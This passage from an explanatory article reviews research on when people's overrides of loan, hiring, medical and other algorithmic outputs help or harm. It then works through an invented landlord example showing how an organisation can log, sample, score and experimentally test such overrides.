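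The average difference favours the officers mainly because they lent more. Differences in loan size explained far more of the variation in their measured contribution than differences in interest rate or term. Approving applicants the AI had rejected also seemed to add value, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the terms of the loans.

The calculation also leaves out any benefit from the AI's avoiding bad borrowers. When the AI recommended rejection, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the AI's suggested amount to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, and that this substitute would have had the same repayment record as the real borrower. If the AI was right that an applicant was a poor risk, the substitute would probably have repaid more reliably.

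This matters less at a lender that rarely loses the money it lends. About 16% of the borrowers were at some point at least 10 days late, but the company nearly always recovered the principal. China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may pressure borrowers through their relatives and business associates. Larger loans to people the AI had rejected could cost a lender much more if it can't collect this way.

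The sample contains only approved loans, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping rejected applications. According to the company, officers rarely reject applicants the AI approves, so most of the missing applications are probably ones that both the officer and the AI rejected. The study therefore provides little evidence about high-side overrides.

### When officers add less

On average, the officers' contribution was only about 0.2% of the amount lent, and their decisions reduced the calculated profit on about 43% of loans. Chen and colleagues looked for circumstances in which the officers did better or worse. The table gives the difference from other loans in percentage points of the amount lent, so one point on a CNY 100,000 loan is CNY 1,000.

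| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind on number of approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Borrower has loans from other institutions | 38% | −1.47 |
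| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Approval around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 |
| Approval during the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |

The first two rows are examples of soft information. The next two suggest that officers sometimes had reasons other than expected profit to approve a loan. The company encouraged competition by showing each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind could catch up by approving weaker applications.

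Chen and colleagues treat other loans and repeated document requests as signs that officers distrusted the AI. They argue that an AI is better at analysing complicated debts, so officers should change its recommendations less in those cases. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". But an officer might request a document for a good reason, and the effect of these requests was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the circumstances together. Holidays and busy hours are indirect measures of fatigue.

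In July 2024, the company began to give equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and the number that defaulted when evaluating them. The penalty for shared origins fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, and notes about family support became more valuable. However, the penalty for being behind on approvals grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points, and the penalties for signs of distrust and fatigue also grew. The new policy applied to every officer at once, so other changes that year may have contributed.

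A field experiment at a large bank gives stronger evidence about approval targets. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013), the bank switched some small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. These officers made 31% more loans, and the likelihood of default rose by 28%. They used more discretion in approving loans, but their risk assessments did not help predict who would default.

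Officers can also misread soft information when they have no incentive to approve a bad loan. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) studied the internal reports of a large American credit union. It found that using soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays. The same was true when the officer had previously worked in sales, and when the officer and borrower were both men. On average, though, soft information was associated with fewer bad loans, according to Minnis's discussion of the paper.

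### Machine against human underwriting of car loans

In the largest experiment, reported in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021), an American car lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either human underwriters or an automated system that made the whole decision. The applications led to about 140,000 loans.

The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans, a return of about 29.1% compared with 26.4%. Their interest rates averaged 0.44 percentage points higher, but borrowers were still 6.8% less likely to default (about 21.9% compared with 23.5%), so the machine's selection or pricing of loans also led to fewer losses.

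The human underwriters may have been trying too hard to win business. Car dealers invite several lenders to bid for each loan, and a low interest rate makes a bid more attractive. This lender also restricted risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved unusually many loans just below that limit, often to risky borrowers at low rates. On these loans, the machine's profit advantage rose to 27.9%.

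The machine also did especially well on complex loans, where default was hard to predict. The published version, *Rise of the Machines* (2024), found that people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. A complex application can contain a lot of hard information that is difficult to combine. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) found that a machine-learning model used such information much better than loan officers did, partly because the officers overreacted to striking accounting figures. But those figures also prompted the officers to gather more soft information.

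### Do credit overrides usually do harm?

The car-loan experiment is strong evidence for automating that lender's decisions, but it doesn't measure the effect of overrides. As in the older studies of experts and formulas, its human underwriters decided cases from scratch instead of reviewing the machine's decisions.

The studies in which officers could override a system don't support a general claim that overrides do harm. The slider experiment is the best of them, because it randomly assigned discretion and measured what borrowers did next. More discretion helped overall, but only because of firms the model had little data on. The average result in the Chinese study also favours the officers, but it depends too heavily on assumptions about loan size and default to show that they did better than the AI. The Spanish results suggest that officers can do harm when they approve nearly everyone,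 since the riskier loans brought in no extra interest to cover the losses.

The case for allowing low-side overrides is therefore strongest when the borrower has a thin record, the officer has learned something specific about the borrower, and the officer's pay doesn't depend on making the loan. It is weaker when the officer is only reinterpreting figures the model already has. These studies provide almost no guidance on high-side overrides.

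## Why people replace correct outputs

Harmful overrides also occur outside sales, hospitals, courts and banks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly show what happens when people can override.

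On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), which is usually considered small. When the AI was better alone, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below it, but when people were better alone, the combination scored 0.46 above them.

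One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their overrides added four more errors per 100 reviews than they fixed. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so their overrides fixed 17 more errors per 100 pictures than they added. Because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference must come from which outputs people replaced and which answers they gave instead. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

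A later meta-analysis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first meta-analysis. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone. In those, humans and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The margins of error overlap with the earlier figure, so this doesn't show that the problem has grown. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

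### Seeing the model make a mistake

People can lose confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are larger. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as admissions officers and predict how real business students had ranked in their class. A statistical model predicted the same students' ranks from the same data. Some participants first made 15 forecasts and, after each one, saw their own answer, the model's answer and the actual rank. Others saw only their own results, only the model's, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more forecasts would depend on their own answers or the model's.

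In the practice round, the model was off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. In another task, ranking American states by airline passengers, people's errors were about twice the model's. Across five studies, 83% of the people who watched both perform saw the model do better. Yet people who had watched both were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. This held even among those who had seen it do better, though in one of the four studies that tested this, the difference could be due to chance.

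In the first study, participants who saw only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among those who saw no results. Seeing their own larger errors hardly changed participants' confidence in themselves. But the bet covered all ten forecasts, so the experiment shows why people abandon a model but not which outputs they would replace if they could choose case by case.

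People don't seem to start out hostile to algorithms. In Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants had to hand a prediction to either an algorithm or another person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although they knew both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. They never saw how any particular prediction turned out, which may be why the known average error didn't deter them.

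People's willingness to rely on a model also depends on how obvious its mistakes are. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman) reports four experiments on errors that even a person with little expertise can recognise. These errors put people off both a predictive model and a large language model more than equally wrong errors that were harder to spot. Participants also avoided another person who made the same blatant mistake, so the reaction is not only a prejudice against machines. A model that is usually right but occasionally absurd may therefore provoke more harmful overrides than a less accurate model whose errors look reasonable.

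### Overrating one's own information

In another study, Dietvorst and colleagues varied what counted as a good forecast. Some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth. Others had to get within five percentiles, or earned more the smaller their average error was. Those with the looser target were more confident in their own forecasts (3.2 out of 5, compared with 2.7) and less likely to choose the model. The looser target also made the model's forecasts more likely to succeed, but participants' confidence in the model hardly changed.

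People can also misjudge how much their information adds to the AI's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They imagine a pool of equally reliable facts, some known to the person and some used by the AI. The overlap is the share of the AI's facts that the person already knows. A person who ignores the overlap treats the AI's estimate as independent of their own and so counts the shared facts twice.

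Suppose an AI estimates a house's value from eight facts, and an estate agent estimates it from two. She then replaces the AI's figure with a weighted average of the two estimates, giving the AI's four times the weight because it uses four times as many facts. The table shows the average squared error, on a scale where an estimate from a single fact would score 100.

| The agent's two facts | AI alone | Agent's combined figure | Best possible combination |
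|---|---|---|---|
| The AI used neither | 12.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| The AI used one of them | 12.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| The AI used both | 12.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |

A person can make an AI's valuation worse by adjusting it, even if she doesn't overrate her own judgement and knows exactly how accurate her estimate and the AI's are. Suppose she knows two facts, and the AI has already used both along with six others. Her adjustment makes the valuation worse because it gives her two facts more weight than the other six. If both facts are new to the AI, the same procedure gives the best possible result.

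Double counting can also make people accept a wrong output. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%, because the second flag adds no new evidence.

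In the full mathematical model, the effect of the AI's help depends on the overlap. With little overlap, the AI improves people's decisions even if they double count. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse than having no AI, while a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them. These results are theoretical, but the radiologists described earlier did double count, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

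Hiring managers also seem to overrate what they know. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. New workers stayed about 15% longer after the companies introduced the test. Managers who overrode the ratings more often hired workers who left sooner, even when they were choosing from similar applicants. If the overrides had mostly reflected useful private information, those managers should have done better. Employers care about more than length of stay, but high turnover is expensive in jobs like these.

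### Different goals and rewards

Some people override a model because they want something it was not designed to achieve. IESE Insight describes software that recommended clearance prices at the fashion chain Zara. It was designed to maximize revenue by the end of the sale, which could mean cautious markdowns at first. Managers focused on the remaining stock ignored its recommendations. Their overrides look harmful when judged by revenue, but less so if the goal is to clear stock. At a consumer electronics firm, managers overrode similar software more than 80% of the time.

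Other people may barely use the output. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. For each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but showing officers the higher score did not noticeably improve an applicant's chances. Many officers who rejected someone with a high score were probably not reacting to the score. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether ignoring the score did any harm.

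Prejudice can also lead people to replace correct outputs. In the Kentucky bail reform described earlier, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to Albright. But overrides can reduce such disparities too. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the staff's decisions reduced it to nine.

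Employers' reactions also affect whether workers override AI. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, workers could follow an AI's recommendation or make their own decision, and managers then set their bonuses. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions* reports that managers paid less to workers who overrode the AI, even when the override led to a better result. A manager might reasonably suspect that one good result was luck, but a worker who expects to lose money even for a successful override has little reason to correct an error they have noticed.

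That pressure leads to too few overrides, but workers who want to look useful have the opposite incentive. If a radiologist accepts every AI reading, the hospital may wonder why it needs the radiologist. And if only skilled workers overrode the AI, overriding it would signal skill, so less skilled workers would have a reason to override correct outputs. Fildes and Goodwin suspected a similar motive in the planners who made tiny changes to sales forecasts. The loan officers who approved weak applications to meet their targets had a more direct incentive.

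### Explanations

Companies often add explanations to help people spot bad outputs, but an explanation also gives people more to disagree with. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes a study in which employees who allocate stock overruled a model they could understand more often than one they could not. They could inspect and troubleshoot the understandable model, but were more willing to accept the opaque one's recommendations, knowing that colleagues had developed and tested it. A person who changes an output because one step looks wrong can spoil a correct answer, since that step may have made little difference to it.

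Explanations can also have the opposite effect. Car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment agreed with the AI more often when they saw a more detailed breakdown with explanations. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations did not, on average, significantly change how well a person and an AI performed together compared with the better of the two alone.

That average may hide the effect of feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair did 0.3 better, though that gain could be due to chance.

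Berger and colleagues argue that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable and which of its explanations deserve attention. Without feedback, people can be misled by a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer or a clumsy explanation of a right one. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the difference may have another cause. If the argument is right, explanations will be least useful where people learn the outcomes late or never, as in bail decisions and much of medicine.

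### Missing the model's errors

People who replace correct outputs may also leave wrong ones in place. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants predicted how American students had ranked in a maths test, using a short profile of each student and a recommendation. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged. The 184 people in the other group could adjust it, and did so 63% of the time. The adjustments increased the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, yet this group was more confident in its predictions than the first.

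Participants were also slightly less likely to adjust the worst recommendations. They changed 60% of those at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the others. When they did change one, they moved the worst recommendations by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. This was true whether the recommendation came from the algorithm or from another person.

Carelessness is probably not the main reason. The largest errors tend to involve students whose results differed greatly from what their profiles suggested. Participants saw only the profiles, which the algorithm had also used, so they would have had no sign that these cases were unusual. A reviewer with other information, such as a teacher who knew the student, might have caught more of these errors.

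*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the error was easy to see. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work, a list stating which of its five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for teachers whose list showed four correct answers and 2 for those whose list showed only one. The researchers randomly told teachers either that a colleague had given the 5 or that an AI had, and asked what mark they would give.

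When the initial mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers' final marks were about 1.4 marks from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and about 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that this error was 22% larger with the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, teachers were further off, by about 1.9 marks, and the label made no clear difference. In both cases, teachers left much of the error in place whether they thought a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

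Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". The evidence for this is tentative. Teachers gave their opinion of the grader only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when it was harsh. The extra deference to the AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

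Reviewers may also stop looking closely because the AI is usually right. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, presents a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to try. A more accurate AI can then lead to worse decisions overall if people stop catching errors they would have noticed with a weaker one.

Very high agreement with an AI tool can be a sign that people have stopped checking its outputs, but it doesn't prove that they have. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff agree with the tool 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The screen has one button to validate the assessment and another to change it, and staff don't have to record their own judgement first, which makes it easy to accept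 errors. But reoffending is hard to predict, and staff who rejected more of the tool's warnings might have dismissed some of the correct ones.

### Overriding too much and missing most errors

Suppose a clerk checks an AI's decisions on 1,000 insurance claims, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. She overrides 100 decisions, but only 20 of those were wrong, so she replaces 80 correct decisions and misses 80 errors. A manager would tell her to override less after noticing the first problem, or more after noticing the second. The table shows what happens if she follows either instruction and one in five of her overrides is still right, and what happens if she still overrides 100 decisions but chooses them better.

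| Overrides | Errors repaired | Errors introduced | AI errors missed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 160 | 60 | 78% |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 84% |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 87% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 100, better chosen | 60 | 40 | 40 | 92% |

When people override the AI less often, their accuracy rises, though never above the AI's own 90%, and more of the AI's errors get through. If some of those errors are very harmful, such as refusing to pay for urgent surgery, the higher accuracy may not be worth it. To fix more errors while introducing fewer, people have to choose better which outputs to override.

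Some professionals do choose well which outputs to override. Lee and colleagues cite a study of workers on a child welfare hotline whose software sometimes displayed an incorrect risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

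## How to audit overrides

To audit overrides, an organisation compares the model's answer and the person's answer with the correct answer in each case. The arithmetic is simple, but poor records or a distorted idea of the correct answer can make the comparison unreliable.

In this invented example, a landlord uses a model to prioritize tenants' repair requests as emergency, urgent, routine or planned. Staff can raise or lower the priority before they book a repair crew. Over six months, they changed 400 of the 10,000 priorities.

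### The log

The landlord's software has to record each decision as it happens, because nobody can reliably reconstruct one months later.

| What to record | How the auditor uses it |
|---|---|
| Model's output, confidence and version | To know what would have happened without the override |
| Person's judgement before seeing the output, where possible | To tell independent agreement from acceptance without checking |
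| Final decision, and who made and approved it | To score the override and compare people |
| Reason for the override | To find out which kinds of reason lead to good overrides |
| Time of the output and of the decision | To establish what the person could have known |
| Outcome, and who recorded it | To score both answers |

The log should contain the model's output even when nobody saw it. Rerunning the model later may give a different answer, because the model or the data may have changed.

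The model version matters because an override corrects a particular model. In a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, one bank argued that it would be wrong to carry old overrides into a new rating model, because the new model may already account for what staff were correcting. If the landlord updated its model in March, its auditor should score the overrides before and after March separately.

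Asking staff for their own judgement first takes time, so the landlord might do it for a random tenth of requests. Without it, as with the Catalan prison staff, an auditor can't tell whether someone who accepted an output had reached the same answer independently or just clicked a button.

A short list of standard reasons makes overrides easy to count. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD Estimation, LGD Estimation and the Treatment of Defaulted Exposures* (2017), which cover banks' estimates of default risk, recommend such a list wherever possible. But staff in a hurry may pick whichever reason comes first. Also having them write down the fact behind the override in a free-text box helps, because an auditor can check "water is coming through the ceiling" but not "professional judgement".

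When a model writes text, the log should also distinguish edits to the wording from changes to the decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a protocol for work that people share with AI agents, includes a marker for this distinction. Softening the wording of a refusal keeps the agent's decision, while changing the refusal to a refund replaces it. Under the protocol, a high rate of replaced decisions counts as a sign that the agent has poor judgement. It could equally mean that the reviewers have poor judgement, and the log alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

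### The sample

Reviewing all 400 overrides would not tell the landlord's auditor how many of the model's errors the staff missed, because the missed errors are among the 9,600 priorities the staff accepted. Suppose the auditor also checks a random 300 of the accepted priorities and finds 15 wrong. That is 5%, which suggests about 480 missed errors in total. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 290 to 780. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would take a sample of about 1,800.

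The auditor must weight the 700 reviewed cases before combining them, because they include all 400 overridden cases but only one in 32 accepted ones. The model was wrong in 190 of the overridden cases and 15 of the 300 accepted ones, which is an error rate of 29% without weighting. Counting each accepted case 32 times gives about 670 errors in 10,000 requests, or 6.7%.

Auditors can find more missed errors with the same effort by checking a larger share of the cases where they expect them, such as low-confidence outputs and cases where a person first disagreed with the model and then gave way. If the auditor picks cases at random within each group and weights the results to account for the share of each group reviewed, the estimated totals will still be right on average.

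### The reference standard

The auditor needs to know what priority each request should have had. The obvious source is what the repair crew found, but the priority a request was given can affect what the crew finds.

Suppose the model rates a small leak as urgent and a staff member lowers it to routine. The crew arrives three weeks later and finds the ceiling has fallen in, so the leak looks like an emergency that both the model and the staff member underrated. If the staff member had raised it to emergency instead, the crew might have come the same day, tightened a joint and recorded a minor job. The override would then look needless, although it may have saved the ceiling. Crews might also copy "emergency" from the booking into their report, in which case the report would not be independent evidence of how urgent the leak was.

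Bail and credit decisions can prevent the outcome from occurring. In those cases, an auditor can either estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating across judges or run an experiment.

Experienced reviewers can also judge the case again without knowing the model's answer or the person's. The landlord could ask a surveyor to read the tenant's message and set a priority. It could instead show the surveyor both answers, unlabelled and in random order, with "neither" as a third choice. This is quicker, but the surveyor may not think of other answers.

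The surveyor needs the facts that the staff had at the time. If a tenant said on the phone that the leak was next to the fuse box, and the surveyor reads only the original message, a good override will look like a mistake. The phone notes might also reveal the override with a remark such as "raised to emergency", so someone has to remove such remarks first. The landlord should mix overridden and accepted cases, because a surveyor who gets only overrides knows that somebody doubted the model in every case.

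At least two people should review some of the same cases, to show how much the result depends on the reviewer. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes such a check in a study of product recommendations. Two researchers classified 79 AI-written explanations without knowing which version of the experiment each came from or how an AI judge had classified it. The researchers agreed with each other on 97.5% of the explanations. One agreed with the AI judge on 96.2%, and the other on 98.7%.

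Researchers often report agreement between reviewers as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. One study used plain percentages when checking whether explanations were factually supported, because nearly all of them were, and kappa is misleading when almost every item gets the same rating. Suppose two surveyors check 100 accepted priorities. Both approve 96 of them, and each rejects two that the other approves. They agree 96% of the time, but kappa is about zero because two people who each approved 98% at random would agree about as often.

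Raw percentage agreement can also mislead, because two surveyors who approved everything without reading it would agree 100% of the time. Mixing in overridden cases also helps with this problem, because it gives reviewers more wrong answers to find.

Blinding keeps reviewers from favouring the model or the staff, but they can still be wrong. For example, a surveyor who trained the staff may share their mistaken beliefs about which leaks are dangerous. When the outcome is reliably known, the auditor should check the reviewers' judgements against it.

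### Scoring the overrides

Suppose the surveyors' verdicts on the 400 overrides are as follows:

- 150 repaired an error.
- 210 introduced an error.
- 40 replaced one wrong priority with another.

The net value is 150 − 210, or minus 60. To judge whether this could be luck, the auditor can use a paired test (McNemar's test), which compares two answers to the same cases. The 40 overrides that were wrong either way drop out because they don't favour either side. If overrides had no effect on average, each of the other 360 would be equally likely to repair an error or introduce one. The difference between the two counts would then typically vary by about √360, or 19, so

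*z* = (150 − 210) / √(150 + 210) ≈ −3.2.

A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance less than once in 500 audits. The plausible range for the net value is roughly −97 to −23.

Overrides reduced accuracy from about 93.3% to 92.7%. Using the pairing is important because an auditor who treated these figures as coming from two separate sets of 10,000 requests would get a *z* of only about −1.7 and might dismiss the loss as chance. However, the paired test assumes that the overrides are independent of one another. If 50 of them came from one storm, when a nervous supervisor told everyone to raise priorities, the evidence is weaker than it looks.

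The auditor can then break down the total by direction and by stated reason.

| Overrides | Number | Errors repaired | Errors introduced | Wrong either way | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority raised | 260 | 70 | 170 | 20 | −100 |
| Priority lowered | 140 | 80 | 40 | 20 | +40 |
| Reason: tenant gave new facts | 120 | 75 | 35 | 10 | +40 |
| Reason: model misread the message | 100 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
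| Reason: staff member's experience | 180 | 30 | 130 | 20 | −100 |
| All | 400 | 150 | 210 | 40 | −60 |

If all errors are equally serious, the landlord should let staff lower priorities but not raise them. But suppose setting a priority too low is three times as bad as setting it too high. Raising priorities then gains 70 × 3 − 170 = 40, and lowering them loses 40 × 3 − 80 = 40, so the landlord should do the opposite. The landlord should therefore agree on how to weight the two kinds of error before it sees the results, or managers may choose weights that support what they already wanted to do.

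The breakdown by reason suggests that the staff's private information is worth using but their general experience is not. An auditor who tries enough breakdowns will find some that look good or bad by luck, so it is worth checking whether the pattern holds in the next six months of overrides. The pattern may also change if staff learn that "tenant gave new facts" is the reason managers trust and start choosing it for everything.

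### Scoring individual people

Individual scores are much less reliable than the team's total because most people make few overrides. Across the team, 150 of the 360 overrides that made a difference were repairs (about 42%). A person with exactly that average rate who makes eight such overrides has about a 6% chance of making six or more repairs. In a team of 20 such people, at least one would probably appear unusually skilled by chance.

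Statisticians deal with this by shrinking each person's score toward the average, and they shrink it most for people with little data. If a person made *r* repairs in *n* overrides that made a difference, and the team's average rate is *m*, the adjusted score is

(*r* + *k* × *m*) / (*n* + *k*).

This is the score the person would have after another *k* overrides at the team's average rate. The right *k* is roughly *m*(1 − *m*) divided by the variance of people's true rates. If those rates typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points, *k* is about 24, so the formula adds 24 overrides, 10 of them repairs, to everyone's record.

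| | Repairs | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 6 of 8 | 75% | 50% |
| Reviewer B | 66 of 120 | 55% | 53% |
| Reviewer C | 1 of 8 | 13% | 34% |

Reviewer A has the best raw score, but B is probably the better reviewer. The auditor can estimate how much reviewers truly differ by checking how well their scores in the first half of the period predict their scores in the second. Among the mid-Atlantic bail judges, about 70% of the difference persisted. If almost none of the difference persists, the auditor should treat every reviewer as average.

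Shrinkage doesn't correct for differences in the cases reviewers handle. If reviewer C gets all the requests from an old building with unusual plumbing, the model may be easier or harder to improve on there. Assigning requests to reviewers at random gives the fairest comparison.

### Testing for private information

People whose overrides do harm may still have useful information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise*, by Rohan Alur and colleagues, presents a test for this. The test compares cases that look the same in the model's input data and checks whether people can tell them apart.

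Suppose two tenants send nearly identical messages about a damp patch. A staff member phones both, then rates the first request urgent and the second routine. The first patch turns out to come from a burst pipe and the second from condensation. If the auditor swaps the two ratings, both become wrong. If the staff member had been guessing, the swap would have been as likely to make both ratings right as to make both wrong.

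The full test repeats this for many pairs:

1. Find pairs of cases that match as closely as possible on everything the model uses.
2. Count the errors in the human judgements.
3. For each pair, toss a coin and swap the two judgements if it lands heads. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000.

If almost all the shuffled sets have more errors than the original, the people probably knew something that was not in the model's inputs. The test's null hypothesis is that the human judgement and the outcome are independent once the inputs are known. The test doesn't require a model of how people reach their judgements.

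Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard points system, estimates risk from nine characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within that time.

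The physicians were right 55% of the time, because they admitted 86% of the patients and only about 42% had one of these outcomes. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But that rule would have missed 27% of the patients who needed admission, while the physicians missed about 1%. A more cautious rule, admitting everyone with a score above 1, would have missed about 2% and been right 60% of the time.

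The researchers then formed 1,808 pairs of patients, all but 265 of them identical on the nine characteristics, and swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair. Most swaps made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Of the rest, 66 increased the number of errors and only four reduced it. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, all of them identical, 42 swaps increased the number of errors and two reduced it. The physicians therefore knew something that the score left out.

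This result doesn't depend on how much worse it is to miss a patient than to admit one needlessly. Each harmful swap turns one correct admission and one correct discharge into one needless admission and one missed patient, so the number of admissions stays the same.

### Why passing the test doesn't show that overrides help

The landlord's staff would probably pass a version of this test that measures whether their overrides add information to the model's output. The model was wrong in 47.5% of the cases they overrode and only about 5% of those they accepted, so an override is a strong sign that the output may be wrong. But their overrides introduced 60 more errors than they fixed.

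The test detects useful information in people's judgement, but it doesn't measure whether they use that information well enough to improve on the model. Alur and colleagues describe passing it as a necessary condition for people and algorithms to do better together. The physicians passed it even though simple rules based on the score were more accurate than their decisions. They were also making the decisions themselves rather than choosing when to override the score.

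When people pass the test, there is good reason to find out what they know. The Glasgow-Blatchford score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can worsen bleeding. If the physicians were noticing this, a hospital could add it to the model instead of relying on each physician to weigh it correctly.

Failing the test is weak evidence that people know nothing, especially in a small sample. With only 100 pairs of patients, five swaps increased errors and one reduced them, which was not quite enough to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. The same physicians passed easily with 250 pairs.

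Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the later pairs match less closely. People may then pass by noticing a difference that is also in the model's inputs. If the model uses hundreds of inputs, there may be hardly any close pairs. In that case, Alur and colleagues suggest training one model on the inputs alone and another on the inputs plus the human judgement, then comparing them on new cases.

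The test can also give a false pass if the decision affects the outcome. If doctors performed more procedures on patients simply because they were in hospital, admitted patients would seem to have needed admission more often, even if emergency physicians had chosen them at random. In this study, a specialist usually decided on the procedure after the emergency physician admitted the patient, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

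### Experiments that switch overrides off

The most direct way to measure the value of overrides is to apply some and cancel others at random. Each time a staff member changes a priority, the landlord's computer could apply or cancel the change with equal probability. It could then compare the cost of repairs and damage in the two groups, without anyone having to decide what each priority should have been.

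If the landlord ran this experiment on the 400 overrides in the example, about 37.5% of requests would end up with the right priority when the override was applied, compared with 52.5% when it was cancelled. With 200 overrides in each group, the landlord would have a good chance of detecting that gap.

Cancelling overrides also reveals outcomes that would otherwise stay hidden. When loan officers reject applicants the model approved, the lender can cancel a random half of those rejections and see whether the applicants who then get loans repay them.

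An organisation can cancel overrides as an experiment only where both the AI's answer and the human's are acceptable. The landlord couldn't cancel an override that raised a suspected gas leak to an emergency, so the experiment would provide no evidence about gas leaks. Staff who know that a computer may ignore their overrides may make them less carefully.

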